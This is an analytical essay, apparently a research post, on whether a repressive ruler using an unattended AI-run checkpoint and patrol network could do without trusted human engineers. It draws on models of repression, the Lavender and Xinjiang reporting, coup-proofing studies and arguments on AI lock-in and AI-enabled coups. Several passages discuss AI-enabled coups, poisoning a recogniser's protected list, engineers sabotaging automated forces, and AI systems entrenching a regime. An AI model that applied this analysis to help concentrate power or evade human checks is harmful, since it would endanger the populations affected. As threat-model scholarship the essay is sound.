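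Most of what a maintenance agent learns would be in documents (its notes, the code and the logs), which can go out of date as Amazon's wiki did. Retraining the agent on its own work could store some of the experience in its weights, where it would be closer to human tacit knowledge and equally hard to hand over.

A planned replacement could still go well, because the old and new AI could maintain the network side by side for a few months. Naur considered similar close contact essential for training new programmers. A sudden loss would leave no time for such an overlap. US export controls made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days in 2026, and a network relying on it would have had about 54 changes due in that time. A foreign government might also not restore access at all.

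The hardest case is a failure caused by the maintenance AI itself. Its notes may be wrong, and its explanation of the failure would need checking too. A second AI could investigate, but leading models share many errors, and someone or something would have to decide which of the two to believe.

### How long a new human team would need

Suppose the network has 200,000 lines of code, as many as Naur's factory system. If ten newly hired engineers can each carefully read 400 lines a day, they need 50 working days, or ten weeks, to read it all once. Unless the ruler freezes the code, the AI will have made 200 more changes by then. The reading speed is an assumption, and messy code would slow it down. An AI other than the one under suspicion could speed it up by explaining the code.

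The new team could read about the network faster than it could learn to find faults in it. Bainbridge argues that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and Naur's fault-finders had worked on their system for several years. With one serious failure a year, the new team could not rely on real failures to gain experience. It would need to reintroduce old faults into a copy of the network and practise finding them, which is possible only if someone has kept records of those faults.

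The ruler would also need people to hire. General programming skill survives as long as other employers use it, but it may decline if AI writes most code everywhere and fewer people learn to program without AI. A rescue team would most need to be able to debug, understand and maintain code. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that coding agents have moved the main bottleneck to these tasks, though the company that commissioned the survey sells tools for finding the causes of failures and so stands to benefit from that finding.

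## Whether repressive rulers tolerate unreliable enforcement

With no engineers left who can trace its faults, the checkpoint network could repeat the same mistakes for years. How much this troubles the ruler depends on the kind of mistake. A government that answers to courts and voters may face consequences for detaining the wrong person, while a dictator may at first face none.

| Failure | Example in the checkpoint network | What the ruler could lose |
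|---|---|---|
| Harming the innocent | A patrol detains a nurse who resembles a wanted woman | Public obedience, and patrol time |
| Missing opponents | The leader of a banned movement passes every gate | Warning of a revolt |
| Striking supporters | A patrol opens fire on a general's car | The loyalty of people who keep the ruler in power |
| Not acting when ordered | The patrols stay parked during an uprising | Power itself |

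### A dictator who knowingly punishes the innocent

*Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2006) models a dictator who loses power if enemies make up too large a share of the population. The secret police label each person as an enemy or not, and some labels are wrong. The dictator knows the error rate but not which labels are wrong, and must decide how many labelled enemies to execute, imprison or exile.

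share of the population to eliminate = (α − θ) / (*q* − θ)

*q* = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α))

- α is the share of the population who are enemies.
- θ is the largest share of enemies the dictator can survive.
- ρ is the chance that the police label a person correctly.
- *q* is the share of labelled enemies who really are enemies.

As labels get worse, *q* falls, and the dictator has to eliminate more people to remove the same number of enemies. The table applies the formula to a city of one million where 10% are enemies and the dictator can survive if 5% are.

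| Labels that are correct | People eliminated | Innocent people among them | New enemies per innocent victim that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 53,000 | 0 | – |
| 90% | 111,000 | 56,000 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 194,000 | 134,000 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 321,000 | 255,000 | 0.26 |

Bad information therefore leads this dictator to repress more people. But below about 68%, even eliminating everyone labeled an enemy would leave too many real enemies behind.

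The last column is not part of the model, which assumes that repression creates no new enemies. At 80%, every 100 eliminations remove about 31 enemies and 69 innocent people. If 31 relatives and friends of those 69 victims turn against the ruler, the number of enemies has not fallen. Gregory and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that repression could either frighten potential enemies or create more of them.

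### Stalin's three campaigns

The researchers compared the model with Soviet police archives on three campaigns. The first targeted kulaks, the richer peasants. The "mass operations" of 1937–38 targeted political enemies of all kinds, and the "national operations" targeted minorities such as Poles and Germans.

| | Kulaks, early 1930 | Mass operations, 1937–38 | National operations, 1937–38 |
|---|---|---|---|
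| How the police identified enemies | Mainly land and livestock | Vague categories and denunciations | Nationality, recorded in internal passports |
| Initial target | 60,000 | 269,000 | None |
| People executed or imprisoned | 65,000 | 672,000 | 344,000 |
| Share of those arrested | About a third | 85% | Nearly all, on fragmentary evidence |

The model predicts the number of innocent victims to be highest where information is worst, which Gregory and colleagues take to be the mass operations. In 1930, the leadership complained when local officials seized the property of peasants who were not rich, and the police examined tax documents from people who appealed. In 1937, Stalin told citizens to report suspicions even if they were right only 5% of the time, which would mean reporting 19 innocent people for every real enemy.

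The researchers studied three campaigns under one dictator, so they claim only that the facts are consistent with the model. Some facts fit it poorly. They rate information in the national operations as extremely good, yet only 390 of the 4,142 people police arrested in the Perm region's operation against Germans were German. The model also assumes that officials simply carry out the dictator's wishes, but regional police chiefs competed for higher quotas, partly because leniency could get them arrested too. Some of the excess therefore came from frightened officials rather than the dictator's calculation.

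### Accepted errors in Gaza and Xinjiang

According to +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli army used a machine-learning system called Lavender to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff reportedly checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found that 90% were correct. The army then let officers act on Lavender's output without examining the underlying evidence. One officer said that mistakes "were treated statistically", and another spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that it was a man.

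Lavender marked up to 37,000 people, so an error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 mistakes. The true number could be higher, because one officer said they lowered the threshold on days when they ran out of targets. The check also covered only people the system had marked, so it did not measure how many militants the system missed.

The IDF, Israel's army, denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It describes the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts must examine each target independently. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the army's systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) provides some independent evidence that such a tool exists. It cites a 2023 presentation in which an Israeli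 officer described software that learns from known suspects and looks for similar people in the general population. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology.

Even if the officers' account is accurate, it concerns a wartime enemy's territory. A ruler might be less tolerant of mistakes at home, where the victims' relatives pay taxes and work in the ministries.

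Xinjiang, in western China, is a closer comparison because the government was policing its own citizens. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examined the app that officials used with the region's policing platform. Much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drove a car registered to someone else, and it flagged people who used an unusual amount of electricity. According to a leaked bulletin from June 2017, reported in The Irish Times' *China Cables*, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in six days. After checks, officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and criminally detained another 706, together about two-thirds of those flagged.

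Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees whom the platform had apparently flagged. It concluded that officials had detained the vast majority for lawful, non-violent behaviour. One woman, for example, had received four phone calls from her sister abroad. The list gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about 10% of cases, but contained no allegation of violence against any of these people.

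The government may not have regarded these detentions as mistakes. An official told Human Rights Watch that arrest quotas had led the police to seize people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. If a ruler mainly wants a certain number of arrests, or defines enemies loosely enough, almost no arrest counts as a false positive.

The same official said the checking later became a formality. When the platform lost track of someone, tired officials asked whether he had been working in the fields and recorded the answer as yes. These shortcuts probably kept some people out of the camps. An unattended system would not take such shortcuts, so the same rules could lead to more wrongful detentions. The documents and interviews date from 2016 to 2019, and the platform may have changed since.

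### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that rulers cannot ignore errors, because reducing one kind increases the other. They call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". The checkpoint network faces it when it chooses a threshold for the old recogniser, with 100,000 travellers a day and ten of them wanted:

| Threshold | Innocent people flagged per day | Wanted people flagged per day |
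|---|---|---|
| 85 | 23 | 5.0 |
| 80 | 135 | 6.9 |
| 75 | 621 | 8.4 |
| 70 | 2,275 | 9.3 |

With 150 patrols a day, the network cannot follow up all its flags at a threshold of 75. A lower threshold would also subject many more innocent people to searches or detention.

The dilemma gets worse as real threats become rarer. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a population of a million with ten real threats and a system that is 99% accurate. If that figure applies equally to threats and everyone else, the system flags an average of 9.9 of the ten threats and about 10,000 innocent people (999,990 × 1%). At 97% accuracy, it flags an average of 9.7 threats and about 30,000 innocent people.

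Losing two points of accuracy therefore triples the harm to innocent people but barely changes the number of threats caught. A ruler who judged the system only by the opponents it found would hardly notice the decline, but the patrols would notice because they would need 200 days instead of 67 to visit everyone flagged.

Lavender's reported 90% would not apply to such a search, because militants in Gaza were much more common than one in 100,000. If the system wrongly marked 3,700 of about 2.3 million residents, its false positive rate was roughly 0.16%. At that rate, a search for ten people among a million would flag about 1,600 innocent people.

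Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is too strong, because a 99.99% accurate system would flag only about 100 innocent people. They argue more convincingly that such accuracy is unlikely to last when opponents keep changing their behaviour.

Anastasopoulos and Lian use China's Covid health code as their main example. The code gave each person a green, yellow or red status that could decide whether they could travel or leave home. The system wrongly coded some people red, and they went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Anger over these and other restrictions grew into protests in several cities in November 2022. On 7 December, the government abruptly relaxed the rules while continuing to detain some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening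 "threshold whiplash".

Iran's government responded to the protests that began in 2022 by installing AI cameras to detect women breaking the compulsory dress code. Many women kept defying the code, and the cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

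Neither case isolates the effect of errors. An error-free health code would still have enforced lockdowns that people hated, and error-free cameras would still have enforced the dress code. Both governments also stayed in power. The cases are better evidence that surveillance cannot replace force once large numbers of people protest.

### Whether indiscriminate punishment backfires

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that when a state hurts people regardless of what they have done, the violence usually backfires. If obedience does not protect people, they have little reason to obey, and joining the rebels may even be safer. Selective violence, which punishes only those who helped the other side, gives people a reason to comply, but it requires accurate information about individuals. Kalyvas made an exception for cases where one side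 is far stronger, since people then have nobody to turn to for protection. A ruler with the only armed force in the city might be in that position.

Lyall (2009) tested the idea using Russian artillery fire on villages in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. Lyall paired shelled villages with similar villages that were not shelled, and compared how the number of insurgent attacks changed in each. After shelling, attacks in the shelled villages were 24% lower on average relative to the other villages.

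This comparison is fair only if the army did not choose to shell villages that were about to become quieter anyway. Good Authority's *Hangover Treatments* quotes part of Lyall's evidence on this point, which attributes 29% of the shelling from Russia's main base to drunken soldiers. Much of the violence seems to have been close to random, which makes the study particularly relevant to unreliable machines.

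The result is evidence against the claim that indiscriminate violence always provokes more resistance, but it covers only attacks by armed insurgents. Villagers could have become too frightened to fight without becoming loyal. In *Random or Retributive?*, Souleimanov and Siroky (2016) accept that such violence reduced short-term attacks in the targeted places, but warn that this does not necessarily make it effective. The effect also differs between wars. Civilian deaths caused by foreign troops led to more insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, but apparently not in Iraq.

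A ruler who can get away with indiscriminate repression may still prefer accuracy because it is cheaper. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu argues that digital surveillance lets dictators identify committed opponents and repress only them, instead of buying general support with public services. In Chinese counties that introduced surveillance systems, security spending and arrests of activists rose while provision of public goods fell. Similarly, in the Stalin model, better information reduces the number of innocent victims in a campaign but makes repression more attractive relative to holding elections.

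A ruler may cut public services on the assumption that the network can find opponents. If the network then slowly degrades, the ruler could lose the ability to find them without knowing it, at a time when more people have a reason to oppose the government.

### Supporters and obedience

Rulers have been more careful about whom they harm when their own forces are involved. Gregory and colleagues report that during the campaign against the kulaks, the Soviet leadership checked soldiers' mail and protected their families as far as possible. Stalin did have the wives of several close associates arrested, including the wife of his deputy Molotov, and Molotov remained loyal. But Stalin chose those arrests deliberately and could judge how each man would react.

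A machine that strikes supporters by accident gives the ruler no such control. If 1,000 officers and senior officials each pass a gate once a day, the old recogniser would wrongly flag one or two of them daily, or almost 500 a year. A list of protected faces could prevent most of these errors, but it would give opponents a valuable target for poisoning, and it would fail if retraining made the network ignore it. After a few shootings, the surviving generals might reasonably wonder whether the shootings were accidental.

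Failure to act on orders is even harder for a ruler to tolerate. Iran's government depended on armed men who were willing to fire. If each of the network's 150 patrols has an independent 5% chance of failing to start, the ruler can expect to lose seven or eight, which hardly matters. If all of them run the same software and one fault can stop it, there may be a 5% chance of losing all 150 at once. Daily arrivals would quickly reveal an ordinary breakdown, but not a fault that appears only during an uprising, when crowds block the roads and every patrol receives orders at the same time.

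Dictators can tolerate excesses by their enforcers partly because they can order them to stop. Stalin ended the mass operations with a single decree in November 1938, after the police had far exceeded their original targets. A dictator would lose that ability with an unattended AI force that ignored such an order.

By contrast, a ruler can tolerate missing some opponents. In the Stalin model, θ is the share of enemies the dictator can safely leave at large. But the model counts every enemy equally, and 50 members of one organisation are more dangerous than 50 people who have never met, so it matters to the ruler which opponents the network misses as well as how many.

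### Random and predictable errors

The old recogniser misses 31% of wanted people. If the misses are random, someone who passes five gates has only about a 1 in 350 chance of escaping detection at all five. If a particular disguise causes the misses, anyone who uses it can pass as many gates as they like. An organisation can move its members around the city only when the errors are predictable in this way, even though the average miss rate can be the same in both cases.

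The effect of false positives also depends on whether they are random. The old recogniser flags 135 innocent people a day. If these are different people each day, an innocent person who travels daily has a 39% chance of being wrongly stopped within a year. If they are the same 135 people, who happen to look like someone on the watch list, everyone else can travel without worrying about a wrongful stop.

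A ruler might welcome random stops because they can spread fear much more widely. The fear may encourage obedience as long as people believe the network has a reason for each stop. Once they realise that loyal citizens are stopped as often as anyone else, they have less reason to stay loyal. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the exaggerated belief in AI's powers the "panopticon bluff", after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They argue that the bluff can collapse when people see the system fail.

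Opponents can exploit predictable false positives. According to +972 Magazine, Lavender tended to mark police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Anyone who knew that such phones drew suspicion could direct it at someone else by giving one away. In a city that used the same signal, opponents could leave these phones in officials' cars so that the system targeted the ruler's own supporters.

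Software errors are more likely than human errors to be predictable. Guards differ in what they notice, and one who is fooled by a disguise today may be off duty tomorrow. The same recognition software runs at every gate, and it keeps a weakness until retraining happens to remove it.

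## Whether degradation forces a ruler to keep trusted engineers

If a weakness stays in the software until someone removes it, a ruler seems to need someone who can. The argument that no ruler can do without engineers has five steps:

1. Unattended systems get worse over time.
2. Automated safeguards do not prevent this.
3. The resulting unreliability endangers the ruler.
4. Only engineers who are always available can repair the damage.
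5. Engineers whom a ruler needs have power over that ruler.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Systems do get worse, but unevenly. The checkpoint network collects new data on actual travel times every day, so software can keep the travel-time model accurate. But the recogniser becomes less accurate as faces and cameras change, and faults that no test detects build up in the code.

Palladium's *War by Other Means* predicts a similar need for people in armies. Machines may do more of the fighting, while humans move into a "tail" of maintenance, refinement and training. A ruler without engineers would have to automate that work too.

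### Whether stored copies could keep a system stable

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that automated safeguards could work for an extremely long time. An institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people, could store its goals digitally, keep copies in many places and repair any copy that changed. Formation Research, a group that studies how undesirable regimes could become permanent, accepts this argument and contrasts such an institution with North Korea, where each new leader differed from the last in personality, health and ability.

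Suppose the ruler stores the patrols' rules at several sites, and each copy has a 1 in 1,200 chance of being corrupted in any month (about 1% a year). Once a month, software compares the copies and replaces any that differ from the majority. The original rules are lost only if most copies are corrupted in the same month.

| Copies | Chance of losing the original within 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
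| 3 | About 1 in 400 |
| 5 | About 1 in 144,000 |

These figures assume that copies fail independently. A software fault that reached every site at once would defeat the comparison.

The method works because a correct result matches the original file. A retrained recogniser, however, should differ from the old one, so comparing the two cannot show whether a change is an improvement or damage. Even a perfect copy of the 2026 recogniser would still be suited to 2026 cameras ten years later. Formation Research makes the related point that restarting an AI system would return it to an earlier state that no longer fits the world.

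A defender of the lock-in argument could reply that AGI can learn new facts while its goals stay fixed. The ruler could store an unchanged copy of a very capable model, have the model rebuild the recogniser whenever the city changed, and restart it from the stored copy if it began to drift. This would preserve competence as well as goals, and the ruler would need no engineers, provided the AI could collect ground truth, for example by sending a robot to find out who a traveller was. AI could already do much of the software work in late 2026. However, a stored model would keep its original blind spots, and it would still need reliable answers about a changing city.

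Finnveden and colleagues also allow for two kinds of interruption, worldwide catastrophes and intelligent action. Their longest timescales apply to an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to create and defend. An ordinary ruler faces intelligent action from opponents every day, including the use of disguises and poisoning. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century* adds that natural events, such as changes in climate, might also disrupt a society. One example would be a flood that the models could no longer handle. Stored copies therefore preserve a force's loyalty much better than its usefulness.

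### How quickly decay would matter

If a force loses 1% of its remaining working capacity each month, the share of its original capacity left after *n* months is 0.99^*n*.

| Monthly loss | After 1 week | After 6 months | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 99% | 94% | 89% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 94% | 55% | 30% |
| 5% | 99% | 74% | 5% | 0.2% |

Even the fastest of these rates would barely affect a coup that takes days, but the losses add up over years of rule. If the checkpoint network starts with 150 patrols and the ruler needs 100 to put down an uprising, a loss of 1% a month leaves too few after about three years and four months. Starting with 300 patrols extends this to about nine years. New robots can replace those that wear out, but they will have the same software faults as the rest.

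The 1% rate is invented, and real losses may be far less regular. A steady decline gives the ruler warning, but a shared fault could stop every patrol on the same day.

Repressive rulers have tolerated many wrongful arrests, but a police force that does nothing is much more dangerous to them. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999), a study of how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected their governments, explains that an army threatens a regime by actively opposing it, while security services can bring one down just by failing to act. Robot soldiers that froze in their barracks might lose a foreign war, but they could not stage a coup. If robot police froze during an uprising, the ruler could be overthrown.

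Power also depends on what people believe about the force. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote "AI-Enabled Coups", draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to be on the winning side, so a coup succeeds when they expect it to. Davidson suggests that a plotter who controlled a tenth of an automated force could win if the other nine-tenths did nothing in a crisis.

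A half-broken force could therefore keep people obedient for years if nobody tested it. After one public failure, the ruler might lose control much faster than the table suggests. Patrols that stop whenever they receive conflicting instructions could also help a plotter by not intervening.

### Alternatives to a permanent staff

A ruler who needs repairs has several ways to get them, or to need fewer.

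| Arrangement | Advantage | Whom the ruler still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A small loyal team | Can respond at once | A few engineers |
| A foreign supplier | Provides skills the country lacks | A company and its government |
| Occasional overhauls | Engineers have access only for short periods | Whoever carries out the overhaul |
| A simpler system | Needs fewer changes | Fewer engineers, but perhaps more guards |

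Automation makes it much easier to find enough loyal people. Quinlivan describes how rulers filled sensitive posts from a "community of trust", such as a family, tribe or religious minority. These groups were often too small to police a country. Keeping order by force can take 20 security staff per 1,000 residents, as in Northern Ireland. Syria's Alawites, about 12% of the population, could have supplied only 13.7 per 1,000 even if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had served.

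In a country of 20 million, a force of 20 per 1,000 people would number 400,000, but suppose an automated force needs only 100 engineers. Saddam Hussein's tribe made up about 0.1% of Iraq's population, and the same share of this country would include roughly 2,800 men aged 20 to 39. The ruler could fill all 100 posts from those men if about one in 28 had the skills, and including women would enlarge the pool. Training would then be a bigger obstacle than numbers.

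After 1987, Iraq had to expand the Republican Guard, a trusted elite force that protected the regime, but the inner circle could not supply enough recruits. The regime transferred competent officers from other units and drafted college students. After the Gulf War, it built a new inner unit, partly to protect itself from the ordinary Republican Guard.

A ruler who used foreign suppliers would not need local engineers, but the suppliers can also refuse to help. Forethought recommends that AI companies' contracts with governments forbid help with coups, and notes that a leader acting alone could not remove terms that the technology enforces. The ruler could not arrest the supplier's staff either. Another dictatorship might impose no such terms, but it could threaten to withdraw support whenever the two governments disagreed.

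Occasional overhauls can work against gradual decay. If a force loses 1% of its capacity each month and each overhaul fully restores it, yearly overhauls keep capacity above 88%, and overhauls every five years keep it above 54%. But engineers who visited yearly would find that AI had changed the network about 1,000 times since their last visit, and they would have to learn how it worked before they could safely repair it. They would also be no help if a fault appeared during an uprising and their next visit was 11 months away.

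The ruler could instead make the network simpler. With two changes a week instead of 20, the 1% fault rate assumed at the start would add about one undetected fault a year instead of ten. Barriers that open only for a valid identity card would not need face recognition or risk scores. But they would let through anyone with a borrowed card, and they would only catch opponents the ruler had already named. Some changes would still be necessary, such as replacing parts that nobody makes any more.

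### The need for human judgement

Even a network that never needed repairs would need someone to decide what it should do. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that military AI makes people more important, because machine learning makes prediction easier and so raises the value of the good data and clear judgement it depends on. Both may be scarce in war. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* illustrates the difference between prediction and judgement with an umbrella. AI may predict whether it will rain, but a person must decide whether getting wet is bad enough to justify carrying one.

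Similarly, software might estimate a 30% chance that a crowd will storm the ministry. Whether that justifies shooting depends on how much the ruler fears the crowd and how bad the consequences of a massacre would be. The ruler or an aide could decide this without knowing how to program, so the argument better supports the claim that a ruler depends on people in general than the claim that a ruler depends on engineers.

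It also fits predictive AI better than it fits the agents of late 2026, which can plan and carry out long tasks. An agent that understood the ruler's wishes could make many of these choices itself. Some decisions do need both kinds of knowledge. When the number of flags doubles, someone has to know how the recogniser and the threshold interact, and whether the ruler would accept so many stops.

### Why the most capable engineers may be the most dangerous

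A ruler who does keep engineers may have to choose between competence and loyalty. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models this choice for a dictator picking a close aide, who may get a chance to join a plot. A competent aide can better judge which plots will succeed, so betraying the dictator is less risky for that aide. Weak dictators in particular may therefore prefer mediocre aides.

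In a simplified example, an aide gains 10 by joining a plot that succeeds, loses 30 by joining one that fails, and gains nothing by staying loyal. Three plots in ten would succeed.

- An aide who cannot tell them apart expects 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 30 = −18, and stays loyal.
- An aide who judges plots correctly 90% of the time waits for one that looks strong. Such a plot succeeds 79% of the time, so the expected result is 0.79 × 10 − 0.21 × 30, or about +1.6, and the aide joins.

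Both aides want the same things and differ only in what they know. An engineer who can find the fault that would stop every patrol also knows when a revolt would meet no resistance.

In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the model's creators calls it a "toy model" that is useful for a rough understanding but not for precise forecasts. Gehlbach calls it the first model of this trade-off and describes a newer one in which the aide can also try to replace the dictator.

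Aides also consider what would happen to them if the dictator fell. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models a subordinate who chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival. Engineers would have unusually good prospects after a fall, because any new government that wanted the network would need them and foreign companies might hire them.

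Quinlivan argues that Iraq's secret police, by contrast, were tied to the regime by their part in its crimes, because they could not expect to change sides safely. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived. A ruler could try to bind engineers in the same way by making them publicly responsible for the patrols' killings.

### What coup-proofing would do to maintenance

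Quinlivan uses the term coup-proofing for everything a regime does to stop its own army from seizing power, and identifies five common elements, each of which could apply to engineers.

| Element | Use in the Middle East | Equivalent for engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Special loyalties | Relatives and fellow tribesmen in critical posts | Recruits from the ruler's own community |
| Parallel forces | Elite units alongside the regular army | A second network with a rival team |
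| Overlapping security agencies | Agencies that watch the army and one another | Inspectors who report separately to the ruler |
| Technical skill in the regular army | Military academies and staff colleges | Technical training without a strong professional identity |
| Money | Better pay for elite units | Very high salaries |

A single head of maintenance would be a particular risk. In 1973, Iraq's only security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly succeeded in a coup despite poor organisation and little political support. Iraq then created several competing agencies.

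Quinlivan's point about technical skill seems to contradict Egorov and Sonin. Skilled officers understand how many units a coup would require, so they are less likely to try one. Those who do try must involve more people and exchange more messages, which makes them more likely to be discovered. This protection works poorly against engineers, because one engineer with permission to deploy software might disable every patrol with a single patch and no accomplices.

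Precautions against betrayal also make repairs worse. In *The Dictator's Army*, a study of the armies of North and South Vietnam, Iraq and Iran, Talmadge (2015) argues that regimes facing serious coup threats tend to waste military power by the way they promote and train officers, arrange command and manage information. A ruler who applied the same methods to engineers might promote them for loyalty and forbid them to see one another's code. An engineer who could see only the recogniser would never find the outdated threshold in the risk model, so the network could decay even though the ruler had kept engineers.

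These precautions may not provide lasting security. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that coup-proofing gives rulers time but leaves the general risk high. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) find that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether senior or lower-ranking officers attempt it, since the two groups have different incentives and opportunities. Engineers may be junior in rank but have more access than most generals, so findings about either group may not apply to them.

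### When a few engineers can refuse

Refusing to cooperate with a ruler has sometimes worked when large numbers of people joined in. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that gave up power because it needed the cooperation of a society that had become widely dissatisfied. With automation, a ruler might need the cooperation of only a handful of people, few enough to watch, pay and threaten individually.

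Slow decay also weakens a strike by engineers. If the network loses 1% of its capacity each month without them, it will have lost only about 6% after six months, and the ruler will have had time to train replacements. Engineers have much more leverage if the network fails suddenly during an uprising and nobody else can fix it in time.

The engineers' leverage also depends on how many of them could do the repair. In the table, each engineer has an 80% chance of refusing to restart the patrols during a crackdown, and a 1% chance each year of being willing to sabotage the network. Both rates are invented, and the engineers decide independently.

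| Team | Chance that refusals block the repair | Chance in a year that enough engineers are willing to sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 engineers, any one can make changes | 51% | 3% |
| 10 engineers, any one can make changes | 11% | 10% |
| 10 engineers, two must approve each change | 38% | 0.4% |

A larger team protects the ruler from a strike but increases the danger of sabotage. Requiring two approvals greatly reduces that danger, but then nine engineers out of ten can block the repair by refusing. In reality, the engineers' decisions would influence one another. As in Singh's account of coups, an engineer might refuse only after seeing that colleagues would too, which gives the ruler a reason to keep engineers from meeting.

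Engineers' pay is unlikely to be a serious constraint on the ruler. Suppose the network replaced 20,000 guards who each earned $10,000 a year, or $200 million in total. Paying ten engineers $1 million each would cost 5% of that. Engineers who accept the money benefit from their position without limiting what the ruler does. But high pay cannot rule out a better offer from a foreign intelligence service, and it does little to persuade an engineer who objects to the killing.

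Engineers could also refuse in secret, by working slowly or falsely claiming that a fault can't be fixed. A ruler who cannot read code would struggle to prove otherwise, but could ask an AI for a second opinion. If the AI could repair the fault, the ruler would not need the engineers. If it could not assess the fault at all, the engineers could lie safely. Checking a repair is often easier than making one, so there may be a period in between when AI can expose the lie but the ruler still needs the same engineer for the repair.
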